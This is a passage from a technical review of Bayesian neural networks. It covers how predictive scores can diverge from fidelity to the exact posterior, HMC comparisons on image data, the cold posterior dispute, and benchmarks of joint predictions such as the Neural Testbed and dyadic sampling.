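In one example, 100 observations have noise that grows with x, but the model assumes a constant noise variance of 1, which is too small. A variational approximation matches the exact posterior almost perfectly. Inflating the approximation's variance moved it away from the posterior but raised its test score, because the wider predictions made up for the noise the model left out. In Yao and colleagues' cubic example, by contrast, approximations scored better than the exact posterior because they were too narrow.

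Using the best-scoring approximation instead of the exact posterior changes the scientific conclusion. The exact posterior puts the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, so x clearly affects y. The approximation gives a range from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so x may have no effect on y.

This can also happen without anyone deliberately inflating a variance. Deshpande and colleagues used SWAG, which builds a Gaussian from an optimiser's path, to fit a straight line to 500 points from a curve. They tried five final learning rates between 0.001 and 10. The highest rate gave the best test score and the worst approximation. Its 95% interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, compared with −1.96 to −1.79 for the exact posterior. Practitioners commonly tune such settings on held-out data, which would have led them to choose the highest rate here.

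Deshpande and colleagues give a third example in which the model has the right form and noise. With ten observations, some approximations that were too wide still scored clearly better than the exact posterior. This is less surprising given how poorly the prior fits the true parameters. The true slope and intercept are −2 and −1, while the prior puts most of its probability on nearly equal values, and only about one in 40 draws from it would be as extreme. If the researchers had drawn the true parameters from the prior many times, the exact posterior would have had the best average score.

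More data can also remove the disagreement between test scores and closeness to the exact posterior. If the model can represent the distribution that generates the data, the posterior normally narrows around that distribution, and the exact predictive distribution approaches it. Deshpande and colleagues reply that almost every real model is wrong to some extent, and that someone with enough data to remove all doubt about the parameters has little reason to approximate a posterior.

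They don't object to log-likelihood as a measure of prediction if the user cares about it. In another of their examples, the model with the better log-likelihood had the larger average error in its point predictions, even with 100,000 training observations. To judge inference, they suggest long sampling runs, simulation-based calibration or models whose posteriors have exact formulas.

### Scores and fidelity on photographs

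Izmailov and colleagues' HMC run allows the same comparison on a modern image network. They trained seven alternatives that need less compute on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each picked the same class as HMC (agreement) and how far its probabilities were from HMC's (total variation). They repeated the test on distorted versions of the photographs.

Four of the alternatives are stochastic-gradient samplers. SGLD adds noise to ordinary training steps, and SGHMC also gives the weights momentum. The cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, and the fourth sampler also rescales the steps for different weights. The ensemble contains 50 networks. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

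| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy (distorted) | Agreement (distorted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGHMC, cyclical and rescaled | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |
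| MFVI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On the original photographs, accuracy and agreement rank the seven alternatives in the same order. Total variation gives the same order, except that the ensemble and the rescaled sampler swap places. Some of this match is automatic because HMC was as accurate as any of the alternatives, so a method that makes more mistakes must disagree with it more often. Ordinary training was about 6 percentage points less accurate than HMC, so it could agree with HMC on at most about 94% of the photographs. Several of the differences between methods are also smaller than the variation between runs.

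HMC had the best log-likelihood on these photographs as well, so a high score was a fair sign of fidelity here. The ranking by calibration was different: according to Izmailov and colleagues, deep ensembles and MFVI were the best calibrated, while SGLD and the rescaled sampler came closer to HMC's own confidence levels. HMC was somewhat underconfident, so a method that copied it faithfully would have been underconfident too. Despite its good calibration, MFVI was farther from HMC than any method except ordinary training.

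The accuracy and agreement rankings differ on distorted photographs, where SGLD was the most accurate method but only fifth of seven in agreement with HMC. Every alternative was at least as accurate as HMC, most by several percentage points. If HMC is a good stand-in for the exact posterior, then crude approximations can be more accurate than exact inference on a modern network when the test data differ from the training data.

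The figures are also relevant to how deep ensembles should be classified. The ensemble was clearly closer to HMC than MFVI was, and about as close as SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues write that it beat SGLD in total variation, but in their own figures it was slightly further from HMC, at 0.115 against SGLD's 0.110.

All of these distances depend on Izmailov and colleagues' three HMC chains. Kobialka and colleagues, who used a different sampler and other networks, found that predictive scores levelled off only after about 10 to 20 chains, though the three HMC chains were much longer than usual.

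### A competition scored on fidelity

In 2021, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a competition that ranked methods by how closely their predictions matched HMC's, so an entry gained nothing from being more accurate than HMC. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning + Q&A*, by Wilson, Izmailov and colleagues, presented the project. The team included Foong and Farquhar, who had been on opposite sides of the 2020 dispute.

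The NeurIPS (2021) rules required entrants to use a specified network for each task, so that everyone was approximating the same posterior. The tasks included CIFAR-10, medical images and regression problems with gaps in the data. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that there were hundreds of submissions and that the winning entries all used approximations with several modes.

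*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the competition's leading results. The winner, Multi-IVON, combined several runs of IVON, a form of MFVI. On CIFAR-10 it had 78.7% agreement with HMC and a total variation of 0.198. The second-place entry, which combined SWAG with SGLD, had 77.8% and 0.219. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above because the competition used a different network. The competition results suggest that covering several modes can matter more than modelling correlations within one.

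A single run of IVON may still give poor uncertainty estimates. *VIKING* (2025), which introduces a rival method, tested IVON on a sine curve and found that it fitted the data well but its posterior samples gave little information about uncertainty.

Rankings by fidelity also depend on the distance measure. The second-placed entry agreed with HMC on the top class slightly more often than the third (77.8% against 77.3%), but its probabilities were farther from HMC's (0.219 against 0.210). On medical images, the second-placed entry was slightly closer to HMC than the winner by both measures. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which samples from a Laplace approximation were compared with HMC samples for a small statistical model. The approximation's Wasserstein distance from HMC was among the lowest in the comparison, yet a classifier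 trained to distinguish the two sets of samples was right every time.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the clearest recent example of a posterior scoring worse than an alternative. It compares an HMC posterior with a distribution trained directly to predict well. On simulated counts from a Poisson-lognormal process, HMC's negative log-likelihood was 12 nats higher than the trained distribution's, and on negative-binomial counts it was 5 nats higher. Both kinds of count vary more than Poisson counts do. HMC's predictions scored within 2 nats of a plain Poisson model's, so averaging over the posterior captured little of the extra variation. On a control data set, all the methods scored the same.

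The same experiments show how early stopping can hide the problem. When the researchers trained a distribution on the ELBO, its validation score got worse almost from the start. Stopping at the best validation score therefore kept the distribution near its initial state, and it predicted fairly well because training had done little to fit it to the posterior.

Neural-network comparisons are harder to interpret because HMC may have failed to sample the posterior well. Sheinkman and Wade fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to a noisy curve. HMC's average predictions were more accurate than MFVI's at every width, but its intervals were too narrow and covered the true function less often than MFVI's. On inputs outside the training range, HMC's coverage fell almost to zero in wide networks. Poor exploration by HMC is a possible cause, as with their deeper networks. Sheinkman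 and Wade left out test log-likelihood because of Deshpande and colleagues' results, but coverage of the true function doesn't measure closeness to the exact posterior either.

*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adds the model's own prediction to the training data and measures how much the fit changes. On three simple models with exact formulas, the method reproduced the exact predictive almost perfectly with between 20 and 100,000 observations. For a neural network, Rodemann and colleagues measured coverage instead. HMC's 50% intervals contained about 68% of the observations, while a flexible form of variational inference came closest to the stated levels. They attribute HMC's result partly to limits of their implementation, so the better coverage doesn't show that variational inference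 was nearer to the exact posterior.

*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) treats it as established that many approximations, such as linearised Laplace, outperform more faithful versions of the Bayesian predictive. Linearised Laplace is therefore useful for making good predictions, whether or not it is close to the exact posterior.

Out-of-distribution tests have a similar problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) compares its uncertainty estimates with variances from HMC on small synthetic problems instead of using such tests, because Bayesian uncertainty depends on which parameter settings remain plausible, and distance from the training data alone doesn't determine that. A linear classifier can be certain about an input far from its boundary even if no training example was near that input. On a benchmark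 that rewards uncertainty about every unfamiliar input, an approximation that grew less certain with distance from the training data could score higher than the exact posterior.

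## Is a model closer to its exact posterior more trustworthy?

Comparing a method with the exact predictive distribution makes sense only if that distribution is worth copying. Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior for whatever model and prior the modeller has chosen, so an accurate approximation reproduces any mistakes in those choices.

### Exact inference with the wrong model

This example again uses the line through the origin, y = wx, with a noise variance of 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on the slope. The true relationship is y = x². Half the observations are at x = 1 and half at x = 2, and their averages at those points equal the true values, 1 and 4. The table gives the exact posterior for the height of the line at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

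| Observations | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.19 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 5.40 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 5.40 | 0.006 |

More data hardly changes the error but keeps shrinking the standard deviation. With 1,000 observations, the true value is 60 standard deviations from the mean. The model is misspecified because no slope gives the true function. The posterior covers uncertainty about which line is best, but not about whether the relationship is linear.

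An unfaithful approximation could do better at x = 3. If it gave the slope a standard deviation of 1, the height there would have a standard deviation of 3, and the true value would be only 1.2 standard deviations away. But its prediction at x = 2 would be needlessly vague, with a standard deviation of 2 even though the line misses the true value by only 0.4.

### HMC on corrupted photographs

A neural network can represent far more functions than a straight line, so it is less likely to exclude the truth, but accurate inference can still produce bad predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC predicted better than ordinary training, SGLD, MFVI and deep ensembles on ordinary test data, including CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews. But it did worse than all of them on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. When the corruption was strong, even one ordinarily trained network did better. With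 the strongest "pixelate" corruption, which makes a photograph blocky, HMC classified 44% of photographs correctly and a single network 69%.

On corrupted photographs, the two stochastic-gradient samplers that agreed most often with HMC were also the least accurate of the four in the same study.

### Weights that the data cannot change

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that don't affect the network's output on the training data. In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies the first-layer weights for these pixels by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the exact posterior for each of these weights is the same as its prior, so every posterior sample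 contains a value drawn at random from that prior.

The random weights on black pixels have no effect until noise turns those pixels grey. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives an input of 0.5 from the rest of the image, and noise raises 100 black pixels to 0.2 each. With standard Gaussian weights, these pixels add a random amount with a variance of 100 × 0.2² = 4 to the unit's input. The unit's average output rises from 0.5 to about 1.07 and varies widely between samples. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weights to zero, so the output stays at 0.5. A deep ensemble has the same protection because it averages networks trained this way.

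The problem also arises when two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, even if they aren't black. The data then constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved this for any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data, assuming independent Gaussian priors with equal variance in the first layer. Their proof extends to convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, if the same relationship holds within every patch.

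They tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation among the training images hurt HMC and a single network about equally. Noise in the 50 directions of least variation badly hurt HMC but hardly affected the single network. Fog was especially damaging to HMC. With one choice of prior, it did no better than guessing on foggy digits, while a deep ensemble was right more than 90% of the time. These experiments used a single chain of only 100 HMC iterations, but the proof concerns the exact posterior, so poor sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of HMC's errors.

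The same mechanism can turn an error in MFVI into an advantage. In the earlier regression with two inputs that were always equal, the exact predictive variance at (1, −1) was 2, while MFVI's was 0.182. MFVI was overconfident relative to exact inference, but its predictions would change less if noise made the inputs unequal. This advantage disappears for a pixel that is always black, because the best mean-field approximation also leaves that pixel's weight at its prior.

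Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues distinguish this failure from misspecification. In the straight-line example, the posterior narrowed around a wrong function. Here the network can represent a robust function, since ordinary training finds one, but the posterior stays wide in directions the data don't constrain. That width is correct given the prior. Using independent Gaussian priors on the weights means assuming that a corner pixel matters as much as a central one, and the training images provide no evidence against this.

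### Certainty about unfamiliar inputs

Exact inference can also give too little uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) illustrate this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* with a model that contains only two functions. Suppose the functions are g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, equally probable before any observations, with a noise variance of 1. If g is the true function, 20 observations typically raise the odds in its favour to about 22,000 to 1. The model is then almost certain about the function's value at x = 1,000, even if every observation had x between 0 and 1.

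That certainty is justified if g and h really are the only possibilities. Uncertainty far from the data depends on how many different continuations the prior allows, and a prior can allow very few.

Some priors produce more uncertainty away from the data. With the common squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), a Gaussian process has the same prior variance everywhere, and each observation lowers the variance only within roughly l of its input. The posterior variance therefore indicates where the training data lie. An infinitely wide ReLU network lacks this property because its prior variance changes with the input and its kernel doesn't measure distance. D'Angelo and Henning found that the network's uncertainty was a poor guide to the location of the data even with exact inference. HMC gave similar results for networks of finite width.

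They also used exact inference in a wide ReLU network to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. The network's uncertainty was much lower for one picture of clothing than for one test digit. The researchers chose extreme cases, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

Making a prior more informative can improve predictions while making uncertainty less useful as a warning that an input is far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to data from a repeating pattern. The one whose kernel assumed repetition had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for the one with a squared-exponential kernel, although both errors varied a lot between runs. But the first model's uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range, where it continued the pattern, and this is appropriate if the pattern really continues there.

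HMC's uncertainty was reasonably useful for detecting unfamiliar photographs. Izmailov and colleagues tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 separated familiar photographs from those in two other collections. HMC's AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 for house numbers. Accurate inference gave a small advantage over deep ensembles, which scored 0.853 on both. A method designed specifically for detecting unfamiliar images did better than both, scoring 0.882 and 0.991.

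### The cold posterior dispute

Corrupted and foreign images are unusual tests, but Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that Bayesian posteriors predict poorly even on ordinary test data. They used stochastic-gradient sampling to draw weights from the distribution:

p_T(θ|D) ∝ [p(D|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the standard posterior, and a lower temperature gives a sharper one, called a cold posterior. Setting T to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

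On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network had better accuracy and log-likelihood at temperatures below 0.1 than at 1. At a temperature of 1, averaging over the posterior did worse than using one ordinarily trained network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling, which sharpens the posterior, was already common. Wenzel and colleagues point out that Osawa and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term by counting the training set five times in VOGN. The ImageNet scores that Farquhar and colleagues used as evidence for MFVI therefore came from a method that targeted a sharpened posterior.

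Wenzel and colleagues tested whether poor sampling caused the effect. They generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, for which exact inference must give the best predictions on average. The best temperature was 1, and their sampler agreed closely with HMC. This is evidence against a sampling error, though the networks had only ten units per layer. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because typical networks drawn from it put nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect.

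Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training photographs. The effect disappeared when they ran the code from Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, and their own HMC samples predicted well at T = 1. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes one proposed mechanism, in which the usual way of adding augmentation undercounts the training data. If training averages the log-likelihood over five versions of a photograph, the photograph counts as one observation, although the extra versions may add some information. A lower temperature compensates by giving the data more weight. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that in simplified settings this correction can match the posterior of a model that handles augmentation properly.

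Augmentation can't explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't augment the reviews. Using the same architecture, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. The two groups used different samplers, and their prior variances were 1 and 1/40, so either difference might explain the conflicting results.

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built augmentation into a valid likelihood in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), and cold posteriors still predicted better. Laurence Aitchison attributed the effect to the curation of data sets such as CIFAR-10. If a photograph enters a data set only when five people independently choose the same label, the probability of that agreement is p⁵, where p is the probability of one person choosing it. The label's log-likelihood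 should then count five times, but the standard likelihood counts it once.

In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci and Roth (2021) produced the cold posterior effect separately with artificial curation, with augmentation and with a bad prior. They concluded that in practice the effect probably has no single cause and no simple fix. This explanation fits the conflicting results better than augmentation alone does.

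Odgers and colleagues have since shown that MFVI can create the effect even when the model and prior are correct. In the earlier example, where the prediction is the average of 100 weights, MFVI gave a predictive variance of 0.5 instead of 0.0099. In a linear model like this, cooling multiplies MFVI's variance by T and leaves its mean unchanged, so a temperature of about 0.02 would recover the exact predictive distribution. Here cooling improves the score because it brings the predictions closer to those of exact inference. This can't explain the findings of Wenzel and colleagues, who didn't use MFVI, but it means that a cold posterior effect in a mean-field network is not evidence against the exact posterior.

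The dispute is still open. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that nobody had fully explained the cold posterior effect, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats it as a reason to question both inference methods and priors. The effect also appears outside image and text classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian agents learning simplified Atari games by trial and error played better at lower temperatures. Neural networks don't always need cold posteriors, since HMC did well at T = 1 on two of the original tasks. But the evidence gives no reason to assume that T = 1 will predict best with a convenient prior and a standard training procedure.

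### Telling a bad model from bad inference

Wenzel and colleagues asked "what is the use of more accurate approximations?" if the true posterior is poor. One use is to reveal the problem, because when predictions from nearly exact inference are bad, the modeller can stop adjusting the inference and change the model or prior.

In the straight-line example, if the modeller adds a squared term with its own standard Gaussian prior, exact inference from the same 1,000 observations gives a height of 8.99 at x = 3, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The true value of 9 is now well within the expected error. Widening the original approximation would have hidden the problem without improving the mean.

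Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues fixed a neural network in a similar way. They had found that unconstrained first-layer weights were causing the problem, so they gave those weights the prior N(0, aΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In directions in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, which keeps the weights close to zero. With this prior, HMC became much more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and was competitive with deep ensembles.

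The repair was incomplete, since HMC still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, and one type of MNIST network needed another specially designed prior. Cooling the posterior, which requires no diagnosis, was less effective. At a temperature of 0.01, HMC did better on some kinds of noise but worse on brightened or striped digits, and its average performance across the MNIST corruptions did not improve significantly.

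Measuring fidelity is also useful when predictions are good. A poor prior and a poor approximation can offset each other, so a better prior may worsen the scores. A modeller who knows only the scores might then reject the better prior. Comparing the method with exact inference under both priors would show why the scores fell.

### If the predictions are good enough

Deep ensembles never had the problem with black pixels, so someone who uses them could reasonably ask why an exact posterior matters at all. Recent comparisons give this view some support. Sheinkman and Wade found that ensembles of variational fits were about as accurate as HMC and needed much less computation. In the comparison by Jordahn and colleagues described earlier, local posteriors stopped helping once an ensemble was large.

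Jordahn and colleagues investigated why. Drawing more than about 200 samples from the local posteriors made no difference, and weighting the networks unequally didn't help either, because the best weights were almost equal. Shrinking the local posteriors usually improved the log-likelihood, which suggests that they were too wide for an ensemble. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width was better than full width or zero width. Some of SWAG's advantage came from the averaged network weights at its centre rather than the spread around them.

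One possible cause is that the researchers tuned each local posterior separately. Suppose every network is 80% confident on average and right 80% of the time. Averaging their probabilities can't raise average confidence above 80%, but it may raise accuracy to 85%, which would make the ensemble underconfident. Extra spread within each network can add to the underconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues also point to crude Gaussian approximations and poor priors as possible causes. They didn't measure the distance from an exact posterior, so the results support using plain ensembles but don't show that more faithful inference would predict worse.

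Scores on ordinary test data are also little help in deciding which prior to trust on other kinds of data. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC's scores on CIFAR-10 and IMDB changed little over a wide range of prior variances. But when D'Angelo and Henning gave one network two different Gaussian priors, both versions fitted the training data well but had very different uncertainty away from it.

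The prior may matter even more in networks with surplus units. Kobialka and colleagues studied ReLU networks in which several units share work that one could do alone. They proved that, near the solutions with the smallest weights, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions. With one input and two units, every split is equally likely. As in their linear example, each weight's distribution grows closer to its prior as units are added. Kobialka and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes the posterior easier to understand and supports using simple Gaussian priors. The risk, as with the black pixels, is that weights that keep their prior can become important when the inputs change.

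If a hospital can test a classifier on thousands of labelled scans from its own patients, good scores on those scans are better evidence of trustworthiness than closeness to the exact posterior is. Closeness matters more when the hospital buys a new scanner and has no labelled images from it. The modeller can still draw networks from the prior and check whether they respond sensibly to the kinds of change the scanner might introduce. But the results of these checks apply to the deployed model only if it is reasonably close to the exact posterior.

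D'Angelo and Henning suggest another check that needs no labels. The tester generates inputs for which the model has low uncertainty and sees whether they resemble the training data. If they don't, low uncertainty isn't a reliable sign that an input is familiar, even when the inference is exact.

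## What do tests on one input at a time miss?

Nearly all the tests described so far evaluate predictions one input at a time. Log-likelihood, calibration error and the total variation from HMC are averages over single inputs, and the overconfidence ratio compares variances at a single input. A prediction for one input is called marginal, while a joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of outcomes at several inputs. Two models can make the same marginal predictions everywhere but very different joint predictions.

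Suppose we know that one coin is fair and that a trick coin always lands the same way, but we don't know which way. Each has a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. A model of the fair coin gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, a log loss of 6.93 nats. A model of the trick coin gives the same sequence a probability of 1/2, a log loss of 0.69 nats. A benchmark that scores each flip separately gives both models 0.69 nats per flip, so it doesn't measure this difference.

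Plots of predictive variance have the same limitation. Suppose two regression models both give the function a standard deviation of 1 at x = 1 and at x = 2. In one model the two function values have a correlation of 0.9, and in the other they are independent. The plots look identical, but learning the exact value at x = 1 would cut the variance at x = 2 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 in the correlated model and leave it at 1 in the other.

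### Acting repeatedly and choosing data

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects a player choosing between 100 slot machines. The player knows that 99 of them pay out at random half the time, and that the hundredth pays either every time or never, with equal chances. The marginal prediction for every machine is 50%. The best strategy is to try the hundredth machine first and stay with it if it pays. Over 1,000 turns, this wins about 750 times on average. A player who has only the marginal predictions has no reason to try that machine first, and one who treats all the machines as fair coins wins about 500 times.

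Joint predictions also matter when choosing several items at once. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a customer. Half the customers almost certainly like film A and dislike film B, and the other half have the opposite taste. Films C and D are each safer, with a 62% chance of pleasing a random customer. But recommending C and D leaves a 13% chance that the customer likes neither, while recommending A and B almost guarantees that the customer likes one.

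Someone choosing data to label faces a similar problem. The Naval study described earlier added one point at a time and retrained after each, so it needed only variances. A researcher who labels five points at once also needs correlations, to tell whether the five points with the highest variance are near-copies of one another.

Wen and colleagues prove that good joint predictions are enough for good decisions. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a set of outcomes, acting on an approximate joint prediction lowers the expected reward by at most √(2·KL), where KL is the expected divergence from the exact joint predictive distribution to the approximate one. For a divergence of 0.02 nats, the reduction is at most 0.2.

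### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for joint predictions in classification. It generates problems from a known random process, and they describe it as a sanity check.

1. Draw a random network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and two outputs. Divide the outputs by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 and convert them into class probabilities. A higher temperature gives noisier labels.
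2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs from a standard Gaussian, and draw their labels from the network's probabilities.
3. Train the method being tested on these data.
4. Draw τ new inputs and labels, where τ is 1 or 10. Calculate the probability p that the true network gives to the whole set of labels, and estimate the probability p̂ that the trained method gives to it.
5. Average log(p/p̂) over 1,000 such sets, and over ten random problems for each combination of settings.

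The labels are independent once the true network is known, so p is a simple product. To estimate p̂, the tester samples M = 1,000 networks from the method's approximate posterior, multiplies the label probabilities within each network and averages the products:

p̂ = (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ pₘ(yₜ|xₜ)

The order of averaging and multiplying matters. Suppose there are only two sampled networks. One gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 at both of two inputs, and the other gives it 0.1 at both. Averaging first gives a marginal prediction of 0.5 at each input, and multiplying the marginals gives two 1s a probability of 0.25. Multiplying within each network first and then averaging gives the joint prediction, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, which is higher because the two labels probably match under either network.

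The score compares a method with the true network, so even exact inference has a positive loss. But exact inference has the lowest possible expected loss, because the problems come from a known prior. Averaging over many random functions removes the advantage that an overconfident method can have on a single function.

Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods on the testbed. Two of them, an ensemble and a hypermodel, use the fixed random functions described earlier, called prior functions. A hypermodel turns a short random vector into the weights of a network. The table gives averages over all the settings, and lower is better except for accuracy.

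| Method | Accuracy | ECE | KL, one input | KL, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop (MFVI) | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
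| SGLD | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were nearly tied on single inputs. On ten inputs, the deep ensemble, dropout and MFVI were still no better than one ordinary network, but the other three methods were much better. Adding prior functions to the ensemble cut its ten-input loss by a quarter but left its one-input loss almost unchanged. Ranked by accuracy or ECE, the ensemble with prior functions would have come last. SGLD did best overall but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

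Prior functions helped most when there were few training points. The plain ensemble's networks tended to learn similar boundaries between the classes, while the networks with prior functions learned more varied ones.

### From joint scores to bandits

Osband and colleagues then tested whether the joint score predicts the quality of decisions. In each bandit problem, a random network determined how often each action gave a reward. The largest problems had 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. On each of 50,000 turns, the player sampled one network from the approximate posterior and took the action for which that network predicted the highest reward. The researchers measured regret, the total expected reward lost by not always taking the best action.

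Regret correlated strongly with the ten-input loss but not significantly with the one-input loss. The pattern held for actions described by 2, 10 or 50 numbers, even though each input in the testbed was described by only two. SGLD was too slow to include, so the correlation is based on six methods, each run with ten random starts. Repeated runs of the same method are not independent evidence about how joint scores relate to decisions in general.

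The experiments are important because the theory doesn't cover such short joint predictions. For a bandit with K actions and T turns, Wen and colleagues prove the following limit for a version of the same strategy:

regret ≤ √(½KT ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) · T

Here the model predicts τ outcomes for every action, and ε limits its joint KL error. With K = 10 actions and τ = 10, the term K/√(2τ) is about 2.2 per turn. No player can lose more than 1 per turn, so the bound is useless at these values. The term falls to 0.1 only when τ reaches 5,000.

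### Why random test points stop working

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already considered scoring joint predictions by their log-likelihood, but rejected the idea because they found that the marginal predictions almost entirely determined the joint scores. They also noted that randomly chosen test points usually lie far apart, so their values are almost uncorrelated. Wen and colleagues replied that joint log-likelihood, unlike marginal log-likelihood, guarantees good decisions. Both can be right, because a score can matter in principle and still provide little information on the test points chosen.

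Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that testing at random points fails when there are many input variables. Their example is a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the bag holds 10,000 coins. A model that treats every toss as an independent 50% chance can never learn which coins favour heads. But if the tester draws a coin at random for each of ten tosses, the chance that any coin appears twice is only 0.45%, so the model's expected loss is only about 0.0003 nats worse than that of exact inference.

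If the tester instead draws two coins and tosses each five times, the gap grows to about 0.74 nats. The proposed remedy, dyadic sampling, works in almost the same way. The tester draws two inputs at random, fills each of the τ places with one of the two at random, and draws a new label for each place. Most sets therefore contain both repeated inputs and different ones.

Repeated tests on a single input can miss a mistake that testing on two inputs exposes. A model that assumes all the coins share one unknown bias would get a perfect score on repeated tosses of any one coin. But after a head from one coin, it would wrongly raise the predicted chance of heads for all the others, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

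The problem also appears in logistic regression. With five or more input variables, a model that always predicts 50% had less than twice the loss of the optimal model, even with 10,000 random test points. Dyadic sampling separated the two models with τ = 10. On a version of the Neural Testbed with 100 input variables, results from ten random points were statistically indistinguishable from marginal scores, but dyadic sampling found large differences between methods, in much the same order as on the original testbed.

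Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on ten real data sets, from Iris to CIFAR-10. After tuning, no method was significantly better than a single network on one input at a time. The methods' dyadic scores differed greatly from one another and correlated at 0.94 with their dyadic scores on the testbed.

The test on real data has a weakness. Each photograph has only one recorded label, so when dyadic sampling repeats a photograph five times, it repeats the label too. Suppose 70% of people would call an ambiguous photograph a cat. A model that correctly treats this as noise gives five "cat" labels a probability of 0.7⁵, a loss of 1.78 nats. A model that wrongly assumes everyone would give the same unknown label gives them a probability of 0.7, a loss of only 0.36 nats. Models that treat uncertainty as lack of knowledge therefore score better, which is reasonable for clear photographs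 but wrong for ambiguous ones.

### Correlations in regression

Wang and colleagues preferred to measure predictive correlations directly, that is, the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) under the posterior for two inputs x and x′. They proposed three tests.

Metacorrelation is the correlation, over pairs of inputs, between a method's correlations and the exact ones. It requires synthetic data, so the researchers drew functions from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, which let them calculate the exact correlations. Metacorrelation measures the pattern of correlations but not their size, so a method that halved every correlation would still get a perfect score.

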